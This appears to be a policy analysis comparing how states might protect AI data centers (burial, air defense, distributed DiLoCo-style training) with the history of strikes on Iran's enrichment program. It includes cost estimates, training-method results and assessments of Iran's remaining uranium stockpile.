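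Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would use only about 0.6 MW, which a few diesel generators could supply. A water flow of 14 liters a second, about as much as a fire hose delivers, could carry away all the heat if the water warmed by 10°C.

Centrifuges last so long that a state can also dig a hall for a known number of machines and expect to use the hall for decades.

### Why a gigawatt cluster does not

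A cluster with 1 GW of IT power gives off at least 1.2 GW of heat at full load, about 2,000 times as much as Fordow. Burying it would require about 20 hectares of floor space, three times the area of the two main halls at Natanz. That would take a lot of excavation, but large mines have comparable areas, and removing the heat would be harder.

The rock around a buried 1.2 GW data center can't absorb its heat. One year's heat would warm almost a cubic kilometer of granite by 20°C, but heat travels through granite far too slowly to spread that widely in a year. A coolant has to carry the heat out. If water warmed by 10°C, as in the Fordow example, the site would need 29 cubic meters of it a second, the flow of a small river. If air warmed by 15°C, the site would need about 66,000 cubic meters of it a second.

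The water then has to release its heat to the atmosphere, a river or the sea, so the site still depends on equipment at the surface, which burying the chips does not protect.

A buried gigawatt cluster needs as much electricity as a large power station produces, and that electricity has to come from outside unless the owner also buries the power station. A buried station that burned fuel would need a steady supply of fuel and air, and the owner would have to remove its waste heat along with the heat from the chips.

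The chips also become outdated within a few years. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if a buried supercomputer needed ten times as many chips, refitting the site would be prohibitively difficult. This is a good argument against expanding a buried site, but it doesn't apply to replacing old chips with new ones. Newer chips are more efficient, so an owner could get more computation from a buried cluster without enlarging its power supply.

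Replacing chips can still be difficult if the new ones need a different kind of building. A hall designed for ordinary air-cooled racks, for example, could not take modern AI racks without changes. The designer of a buried hall would have to guess what chips will need years later, and a cavern is harder to alter than a building on the surface.

### Data centers already underground

Companies have run data centers underground for years, usually in existing spaces. Stockholm's Pionen data center occupies a 1943 civil defense bunker about 30 meters below the city, and the records storage company Iron Mountain has a data center in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, describes underground data centers as an expensive niche that does not suit every customer or landscape. Governments have also buried military computers since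 the Cold War, but little about those sites is public.

One of the largest commercial examples is Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway, which opened in 2017 in a former mine with 75 underground halls and up to 120,000 square meters of floor. It had 37 MW operating in March 2026 and another 43 MW under construction, according to Oladimeji (2026). BeBeez reports 80 MW in use, which probably includes the part under construction. Most of the mine is still empty.

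The company plans to expand the Lefdal Mine data center beyond its current 80 MW. DatacenterDynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* gives a maximum of 200 MW, while BeBeez reports that the company hopes to add 200 MW in a third phase. The total would be 280 MW if that is in addition to the current capacity.

If Lefdal used all of its 37 MW for chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it could hold about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% as many as Colossus 2. At 280 MW it could hold about 330,000, more than Google's Omaha site has today. Burying a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents therefore looks feasible in a good location, but a gigawatt cluster would be several times larger than anything Lefdal has planned.

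Few places have a large empty mine, plentiful electricity and cold water together, as Lefdal does. The mine is beside a fjord, and cold seawater cools the equipment directly, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Lefdal Mine Data Center* (2026). The site uses only 15% more electricity than its computers do. The existing caverns spared the company most of the digging.

### The UAE's plans

The United Arab Emirates lacks Lefdal's cold water, but it has recently had more reason than most countries to consider building underground. It is planning a 5 GW AI campus with American companies, and the Iranian attacks of March 2026 led officials to rethink the design. Six people familiar with the matter described the changes to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

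By their account, the first phase, Stargate UAE, will continue as planned, with some added protection against air attack. It is a 1 GW cluster that OpenAI is expected to use. The rest of the project will probably be data centers spread across the country instead of a single campus. Officials are considering putting some of them underground. Those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, might go inside mountains.

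Storing data or model weights inside a mountain is much easier than training a frontier model there, because storage needs little power. Reuters's sources did not say that the UAE would bury a gigawatt cluster, and the plan to continue the first phase suggests that the country's largest cluster will stay above ground.

Reuters could not determine how close officials were to deciding on the changes, or how the changes would affect cost and timing. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus, but had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Interest in burial has continued, and in November il Giornale's *Strutture sotterranee, l’idea degli Emirati per proteggere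 la propria economia* (2026) described Emirati ideas for putting both AI data centers and fuel depots underground.

### What burial would cost

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that burying a data center deep underground can take three to five times as long as a standard build and raise total spending to "the several hundreds of billions" of dollars. The claim matters to their theory of deterrence, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. They give no calculation or source for either figure.

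The cost is easier to check. In Epoch AI's model, construction, including land and utility works, accounts for $12 billion of the $38 billion that 1 GW of IT power costs, and servers and networks for the rest. Burial should mainly affect construction, because a chip costs the same wherever its owner installs it. If burial multiplies the cost of construction by m:

total cost per gigawatt of IT power = $26 billion + m × $12 billion

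| Construction cost | 1 GW of IT power | Increase in total | 5 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $38 billion | None | $190 billion |
| Double | $50 billion | 32% | $250 billion |
| Triple | $62 billion | 63% | $310 billion |
| Five times | $86 billion | 126% | $430 billion |

Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have 1 GW of IT power and cost $37.9 billion. If burying it tripled the cost of construction, the total would rise to about $62 billion. The total would reach $200 billion only if burial made construction almost 15 times as expensive.

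The estimate of several hundred billion dollars is therefore too high for a 1 GW cluster, unless burial is far more expensive than these examples assume. It is reasonable for a 5 GW cluster, but most of the expense would come from the cluster's size, since it would cost $190 billion even on the surface.

Nobody has built a gigawatt data center underground, so the value of m is unknown. Some parts of the $12 billion, such as land, might hardly change. Burial would add the cost of excavation, which depends on the rock and the depth. A shallow covered hall like those at Natanz should cost much less than a cavern under 80 meters of granite, and it might be enough protection against small drones, though not against a superpower's air force.

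The extra cost is also a smaller share of spending over the life of the hall. If the owner replaced all the chips once at the same price, spending on a 1 GW surface site would total $64 billion. Tripling the construction cost would raise that to $88 billion, an increase of 38% instead of 63%. This assumes the hall can take the new chips without major alterations.

The time burial takes is harder to test and probably matters more. The sites in Epoch AI's data took 1 to 3.6 years to reach 1 GW, so taking three to five times as long would mean 3 to 18 years. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the delay as "several additional years," which fits the faster projects.

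Construction times vary among the few real examples. Iran took about six years to bring Natanz into partial operation and has spent nearly as long on Pickaxe Mountain. But Iran worked on both under foreign pressure, and neither has a matching surface plant for comparison. The Lefdal data center opened two years after its owners announced it, although it uses an existing mine and opened with a small part of its eventual capacity.

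A long delay would put a cluster's owner far behind in a race. If the leading clusters doubled in size every year, a cluster that opened four years late would be a sixteenth the size of the leaders by then. The owner could avoid outdated chips by waiting to buy them until the hall was ready, but the hall would still be designed for a much smaller cluster. A government could build its main cluster on the surface while it dug and move it underground later, but the cluster would be exposed in the meantime.

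A state that wanted a secure reserve instead of the largest cluster would be under less time pressure. It could bury a 100 MW data center, keep its main training cluster on the surface, and still have some computing power if an attack destroyed the main cluster. The objections in *Superintelligence Strategy* concern the world's largest supercomputer, so they apply much less to a reserve of that size.

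### Air defense

Air defense avoids the problems of heat and excavation, and an owner can add it to a finished site. Iran has long used it alongside burial. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2023 that antiaircraft batteries protected Natanz. The UAE's redesign includes electronic jamming and interceptors for drones and missiles, according to three of the people who spoke to Reuters. Another said the UAE would probably also use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling, which could limit the damage from any weapon that got past the air defenses.

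No air defense stops every missile and drone. The UAE intercepted many of those that Iran launched in 2026, as EnterpriseAM notes, but some still reached data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* states that data centers above ground currently cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, which fly very fast and can maneuver. It offers no evidence for this, but a defense that works against slow drones could well fail against such missiles.

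Cost is the other difficulty. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes a warning that a $5,000 drone can take out a $20 billion facility in the Middle East, and that insurers may refuse to cover such a facility.

That ratio makes defense look more hopeless than it is, because the owner has to compare the price of an interception with the damage it prevents. Suppose each interception costs $500,000, a hundred times the price of the drone. Stopping a thousand drones would cost $500 million, or 2.5% of the facility's value, which an owner might gladly pay. But the attacker would have spent only $5 million, and could keep repeating the attack after the owner could no longer afford to stop it.

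Commercial owners are less able to protect their sites than a government with a weapons program. A company that borrows billions of dollars to build a data center has to satisfy its lenders, insurers and customers, which Iran did not have to do for Fordow. The company also depends on the state for air defense, and in a war the state needs the same interceptors to protect cities and air bases. If the UAE spreads its campus across the country, it will have to divide its interceptors among more sites or leave some with little protection.

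## Splitting the work among many sites

An owner can also protect a program by spreading it across several sites. Training a single model at distant sites is harder than serving users from them, but researchers have made it much easier since 2023, and some companies now link their campuses to train models this way.

### Why training has favored one place

In the usual method, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data. For each batch, the group calculates a gradient, the change to each weight that would improve the model on that data. Every group then applies the average of these gradients to its copy. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips may have to update each other several times a second. No group can continue without the average, so one slow connection delays them all.

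Links inside a data center carry hundreds of gigabits a second with delays of a few microseconds, while internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights in the usual way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

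Bandwidth is a bigger obstacle than distance. A signal crosses 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber in 24 milliseconds, which is short compared with a training step of several seconds. But the gradient of a large model can be terabytes in size, and the sites have to exchange it at every step.

Working in step also makes training fragile. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to want training that can continue when some chips fail.

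### Training with fewer exchanges

Google DeepMind researchers introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own data, for a fixed number of steps, such as 30 or 100.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones. The difference represents what it has learned.
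4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. Each site uses the average to update the old shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier updates, and then starts again from the result.

Sites that train alone for 100 steps at a time exchange updates only a hundredth as often as sites that do so after every step. However, their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging the changes doesn't give quite the same result as training together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's main limitation.

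In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) improved multi-site training by having the sites share one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data travel, and compress each number they send to four bits. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion weights, connections of 1 to 5 gigabits a second were enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while the usual method needed 100 to 300 gigabits a second.

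*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, describes a later version in which sites don't need to keep pace with each other. A central program combines updates from whichever groups of chips are ready. If one group fails, the others continue, and the failed group can catch up when it returns.

The team simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year. With eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips. A site destroyed in an attack would not come back online, but the remaining sites could keep training with less computing power.

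### A worked example

Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights, and each step takes five seconds. With a common way of averaging, the data each site has to send per exchange are:

data sent = 2 × (number of sites − 1) ÷ number of sites × number of weights × bits per number

For two sites, the first part of the formula equals one, so each site sends one number per weight. The usual method uses 16 bits per number, so with a trillion weights each site sends 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Now suppose the sites share an update only every 30 steps and compress each number to four bits.

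| | Usual method | Low-communication method |
|---|---|---|
| Time between exchanges | 5 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Data each site sends per exchange | 2 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
| Average rate | 3,200 gigabits a second | 27 gigabits a second |
| Total sent by each site in 100 days | 3.5 million terabytes | 29,000 terabytes |

The method reduces traffic 120-fold, because there are 30 times fewer exchanges and each is a quarter of the size. It reduces the network speed needed by even more. In the usual method, the chips wait while much of the data travels, so the network has to be much faster than the average rate of traffic. To finish each exchange in a quarter of a second, the two sites would need 64,000 gigabits a second, about a third of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. With the improved version of DiLoCo, the sites can spread the data over the whole 150 seconds.

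### What the experiments found

The original DiLoCo experiments used small models, so it was unclear whether the method would work on larger ones. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, dividing the work among one to eight copies of the model. With eight copies, the loss (the model's error in predicting text it has not seen) was 3.9% higher than with the usual method for the smallest model, but only 1.1% higher for the largest. With two copies, the largest model had a slightly lower loss than with the usual method.

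The penalty for splitting the work therefore shrinks as models grow and rises with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single cluster to produce an equally good model, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used eight copies.

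The Google team tested its newer version on models with up to 9 billion weights. With eight groups, the 9-billion-weight model scored 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% with the usual method. Compressing the updates to four bits had almost no effect on a smaller model, but compressing them to two bits raised its loss by 32%.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It reports that this was more than 20 times faster than the usual method, but calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would arrange faster connections in advance. The more useful result is that the run was about as fast as one with all the chips in the same place.

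Other groups have trained models over the ordinary internet. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, on up to 14 sets of eight H100 chips, which spent about 82% of their time computing. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model seven times as large and raised that share to 94.5%. An average of 17 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They sent only the largest changes, compressed to two bits each, and saved the rest for later updates. This made each update 146 times smaller, and they exchanged updates only every 30 steps.

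The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but it did worse on some other tests. The comparison shows that the method works at this size. It doesn't measure how much quality is lost by splitting the work among sites, because the models had different training data and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023.

Avraham and colleagues split the model itself into seven groups of layers. Each participant held one group, compressed its intermediate results about a hundredfold, and passed them to the next. In 40 days, 330 machines, most with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

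| Experiment | Weights in model | Participants | Communication | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | One 8-bit update every 100 steps | No matched comparison |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 copies | 30 times fewer exchanges | Loss 1.1% higher |
| Google team | 9 billion | 8 groups | About 240 times less bandwidth (simulated for 5 billion weights) | Nearly equal |
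| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | About 17 | Over 4,000 times less data | Mixed, against older models |
| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | 330 machines | About 100 times less data between layers | Close to a centralized run |

These runs are tiny by frontier standards. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a piece of text), so training Lidin and colleagues' model on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Colossus 2 could do that many in about eight minutes at a third of its peak speed. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a version of the method for models with over 100 billion weights, but no published experiment has tested these methods near frontier scale.

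Institutions that pool their chips also face practical problems such as firewalls, incompatible software and slow connections (*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, 2026). A single company or government could avoid many of these problems by building all the sites to the same design.

### Linking large campuses

Companies with enough money can build faster connections. In October 2025, Microsoft opened a data center in Atlanta and linked it to another under construction in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) away, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the company has 120,000 miles of optical fiber for a network dedicated to AI and plans to connect more sites. Microsoft spread the work across sites because of the availability of land and power.

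Microsoft describes the linked sites as a system for training one model but does not name any model it has trained this way. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that training now consists of several kinds of work, which the company can assign to different sites. The network is therefore useful even if the most demanding part of training stays in one place.

Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several data center buildings near each other, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites both examples and estimates how far companies could take this approach.

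Epoch AI imagined a 10 GW training run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion weights and exchange gradients after every step, so splitting the work would not reduce the model's quality. Each step would take about five seconds of computing, and each exchange would send 1.1 million gigabits over connections of 6 million gigabits a second, taking about 220 milliseconds. The delays would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

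Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centers. Nobody has built this network, and each connection would need 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable. But even if it cost ten times as much, it would still be a small part of the project's budget.

Such a network would give an attacker more targets, but they would be easy to find. Each site would use 300 to 800 MW. The smallest would have about 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than Google's Omaha site has today. Losing the largest would reduce the owner's computing power by about 8%.

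Epoch AI expects companies to keep building the largest campuses they can and to split training only when they can't get enough power in one place. A single campus is simpler to run, needs fewer permits and can support future training methods that might need more communication. These are commercial reasons, and a company or government that feared an attack might split training sooner despite the extra difficulty.

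### Work that spreads more easily

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is as easy to spread among sites as serving users, where each request is a separate job. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as a math problem, and software scores them. The developer then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

Making the attempts means running the model, which can take more computing time than adjusting the weights. A distant site needs a recent copy of the model and sends back mostly text. The copy can be a few updates old, often two to five, so the site can keep working while a new one arrives.

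In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-weight model in this way. The machines making the attempts used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the weights. But the company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place, which suggests a single cluster is still more convenient when available.

As reinforcement learning takes up more of the computation in AI development, less of the work has to happen at one site. Destroying the largest cluster might then interrupt only part of a project.

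### How concentrated AI compute is

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's AI computing capacity at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest site had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total.

The largest site's share of the world's AI computing power has probably grown. The IT power in Epoch AI's catalog and the catalog's estimated coverage imply about 33 million H100-equivalents worldwide, assuming one kilowatt each. Colossus 2, the largest site, has about 4.5% of them, though the share could be from 3 to 8% because the catalog's coverage is uncertain.

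Commercial enrichment is more concentrated than this. The French centrifuge plant at Tricastin has 12% of the world's enrichment capacity.

For an attacker who wants to stop one project, a site's share of that project's computing power matters more than its share of the world's. If a company divided its chips equally among three sites, destroying one would remove a third of its computing power, even if the site had only 1% of the world's. But the company might be able to rent replacement capacity, and a large world supply would make that easier.

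### Whether a hidden network would be caught

Distributed training makes small hidden sites more important. Ten sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would have as much computing power as one site with 100,000, though Epoch AI estimates that splitting the work among them would waste roughly a third of it. Each site would be near the size at which detection becomes difficult even without concealment.

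The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed a treaty that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that a cheater could train a model on thousands of clusters just below this limit.

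MIRI proposes limiting memory as well, to 1,280 gigabytes per unregistered cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. The researcher simulated distributed training and found that this limit would nearly double the cost of cheating and require five times as many clusters. A frontier-scale run would then need tens of thousands of clusters, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI argues that some technicians would report the operation, that governments would already have located most chips, and that inspectors who found one cluster might trace the others. It concludes that such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret.

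The argument is persuasive for the treaty it describes, although the simulation extrapolates to larger runs than anyone has tried. It is much weaker for an attacker acting alone, because the cheater needs tens of thousands of clusters only if a treaty keeps each one tiny. A state that had not signed the treaty could keep inspectors out and use a few sites with thousands of chips each, and far fewer people would have to know about them.

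Volunteers and small companies also train models over the internet. Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that these groups can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

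### Data centers in orbit

Several companies, including Google and SpaceX, want to put data centers in orbit, which would disperse computing power beyond the reach of many weapons but would not hide it. Generating 1 GW would take about 3 square kilometers of solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. The heat could leave only as radiation, which would need nearly another square kilometer of radiators at 50°C.

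An owner could divide a gigawatt of computing among 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, but other states can watch launches and track satellites from the ground. To train a model together, the satellites would also have to exchange updates, as sites on the ground do.

### Dividing a centrifuge plant

Centrifuges are easier to divide among sites than a training cluster. A large plant consists of many cascades, which are groups of centrifuges connected by pipes, and each cascade can work without the others. A state could put the 50,000 centrifuges that Iran planned for Natanz into 50 halls of 1,000 and make about as much enriched uranium of the same quality, though it would have to pay for more buildings, gas-handling equipment and guards. If one hall shipped partly enriched uranium late, the hall waiting for it would be delayed, but the others could keep running.

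A small part of an enrichment program is also more dangerous by itself than a small part of a data center. Habib's plant, which would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, would fill one of the 50 halls, so an attacker who destroyed the other 49 might still fail to prevent a bomb. By contrast, one-fiftieth of Colossus 2 would take about 20 months to perform 10²⁷ operations, which the whole site could do in 12 days.

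## What strikes on enrichment plants destroyed

Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's enrichment program repeatedly, at first through sabotage and since June 2025 mostly from the air. By most accounts, they have destroyed or disabled every centrifuge Iran was known to have installed. But outsiders have lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

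Israel also bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Those attacks are weaker comparisons because a reactor is a single large machine, while an enrichment plant has thousands of interchangeable ones. Neither reactor had started operating, so the strikes left no product behind, whereas the owner of an enrichment plant can move uranium that is already enriched.

### Sabotage before 2025

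The Stuxnet computer virus, which became public in 2010, mainly affected enrichment operations such as those at Natanz, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran's Main Nuclear Facilities*. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the virus destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months.

In April 2021, while Iran was still replacing a centrifuge workshop it lost in a July 2020 explosion, another explosion cut power to the Natanz plant. An Iranian official said the second explosion damaged or destroyed several thousand centrifuges. Within a week, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level up to then.

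Two months later, drones attacked a factory at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran had moved the work to Isfahan by January 2022 and also repaired the factory, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

None of these attacks stopped enrichment for long. By June 2025, Iran had nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed, more than twice as many as when Stuxnet struck. The sabotage may still have slowed the program, but nobody knows how many centrifuges Iran would have had without it.

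### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between June 13 and 24, 2025, and American aircraft and missiles struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on June 22. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven affected facilities that had contained declared nuclear material: the main and pilot enrichment plants at Natanz, the enrichment plant at Fordow, and four plants at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel. The attacks also affected an unfinished research reactor, but not 13 other declared facilities.

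Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites, so damage assessments rely mostly on satellite images. At Natanz, the IAEA saw signs of direct impacts on the underground enrichment halls. At Fordow, which is far deeper, it could say only that it expected "very significant damage."

Albright and colleagues reviewed the sites again five months after the strikes. At Natanz, the pilot plant was still in ruins, and Iran had repaired neither the electrical equipment nor the buildings. At least 19 of the plant's cooling units were scattered around the complex, probably to protect them from another attack. Their placement also showed that the plant wasn't running. Fordow had been almost inactive since July. At Isfahan, Iran had not tried to rebuild the plant that turned uranium into the gas that centrifuges need, and the condition of the nearby tunnels was unknown. The centrifuge factory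 at Karaj was in ruins again.

In September 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges, leaving "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the plants that were hit, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Albright and colleagues at the institute later concluded that Iran could no longer enrich uranium in any significant way or make many centrifuges.

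The figure of 22,000 is the number of centrifuges installed before the attack. It equals the number destroyed only if none survived in working order. That is plausible, because a sudden loss of power or a strong shock can ruin a fast-spinning rotor, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Brian O'Neill, who teaches intelligence at Georgia Tech, as writing that the limits of such damage assessment remain "stubbornly familiar" even though sensors are much better than in the 1991 Gulf War.

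| Part of the program | Condition after June 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges | Destroyed or inoperable | Satellite images and IAEA reports |
| Uranium conversion plant at Isfahan | Destroyed | Satellite images |
| Known centrifuge factories | Destroyed or badly damaged | Satellite images |
| 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% | Probably survived | No sign of its destruction, but no inspections |
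| Centrifuges built but never installed | Unknown | The IAEA had already lost track of production |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Unknown | Inspectors never saw it |
| Tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain | No visible damage | Satellite images |
| Expertise | Reduced by an uncertain amount | Reports of scientists killed |

### How the estimates of delay changed

The first public assessments disagreed sharply. Within days of the American strikes, the press obtained an early Pentagon assessment that the attacks had not destroyed the core components of Iran's nuclear program and had probably set it back by only a few months. Its analysts had low confidence in this conclusion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. The White House press secretary called the news report about the assessment "flat-out wrong," according to NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's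 nuclear program was only set back 'a few months'* (2025). Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, based on commercial satellite images, found "massive damage" and a significant setback.

American intelligence agencies later estimated a longer delay than the Pentagon first had. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026, citing three anonymous sources, that before the strikes the agencies thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterward, the agencies thought it would need about nine months to a year, so by this measure the strikes added roughly six months.

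These estimates describe how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to, so a country can remain a year away from one indefinitely. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons, and American intelligence agencies say it stopped developing a warhead in 2003.

The agencies gave the same estimate in May 2026, after two months of another war. If they were right, Iran had regained little of its lost capability in ten months, and the second war had not taken much more away. The estimate may instead have stayed the same because the agencies had little new information.

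The agencies' estimate and the institute's conclusion conflict less than they appear to. The institute described what Iran could produce at the bombed plants, while the agencies estimated how soon it could make one bomb by any route. Iran could lose all three plants and still have a route to a bomb, because it already had most of the enriched uranium it would need.

### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing began. Most of it was enriched to 5% or less, the level for reactor fuel, but 184.1 kilograms were enriched to about 20% and 440.9 kilograms to about 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, or 98%, of the 60% material. They have not been able to verify any of the stockpile since.

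Enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The formula for separative work shows how little remains. If Iran enriched all 440.9 kilograms to 90% and left 20% uranium-235 in the tails:

weapons-grade uranium = 440.9 × (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 252 kilograms

separative work = 252 × V(0.90) + 189 × V(0.20) − 440.9 × V(0.60) ≈ 560 SWU

The result would be about 25 kilograms for each of the ten bombs that the IAEA thinks the stockpile could supply, and each bomb would take about 56 SWU of further enrichment. Kemp's reference plant, which starts with natural uranium, needs about 4,700 SWU per bomb. Iran had therefore done almost 99% of the enrichment work before the first strike.

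A plant like the one Habib described, with 1,000 older centrifuges and a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, could in theory do the remaining enrichment in about six weeks, though it would take longer in practice because no plant is perfectly efficient. Iran would also have to turn the uranium gas into metal and make a working weapon. The strikes destroyed its known facilities for making uranium metal at Isfahan, and that loss may have delayed a first bomb as much as the loss of the centrifuges did.

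The uranium is also easy to store. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the 60% material would take up about 130 liters, although Iran has to divide it among many containers for safety. A satellite could miss a shipment of that size.

Outsiders infer the uranium's location mostly from where it was before the attack. According to Slattery and colleagues, the IAEA thinks about half was in the tunnels at Isfahan. In November 2025, the agency still assessed that the uranium was at Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz, although Iran could have moved it within those sites. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused.

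Israel, however, believes Iran stored part of the uranium at Pickaxe Mountain, along with advanced centrifuges, according to Yeung's *What is Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists three places besides Isfahan where some of it may be: Fordow, an older tunnel complex near Natanz, and Pickaxe Mountain.

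Some of this uranium may be trapped behind collapsed rock, and Iran would have to dig it out to use it. Foreign governments watch these sites closely, so a large excavation might give them enough warning to attack again. But that depends on how well they know where the uranium is.

### Spare machines, expertise and tunnels

Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it built but never installed. Iran stopped giving inspectors access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and in June 2022 it had the IAEA's monitoring equipment removed. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never fully reconstruct the record of Iran's centrifuge production. This gap is older than the strikes, but it became much more important once the known machines were gone.

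Israeli intelligence says Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain in autumn 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). The claim is unconfirmed, but even 1,000 centrifuges, less than 5% of the number Iran lost in June 2025, would be enough to finish enriching the 60% uranium.

The loss of expertise is harder to judge. Israel killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," and that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. Designs and data survive in copies, but only particular people have the practical skill to make a design work, and replacing them takes years. But Iran has run centrifuges for two decades, and many of the people who know how to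 build and operate them are presumably still alive.

### The war of 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended. American strikes concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry, while Israel also hit nuclear sites. The IAEA reported damage to entrance buildings at the main Natanz plant and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. The attacks also hit the Karaj centrifuge factory again and a plant that processes uranium ore.

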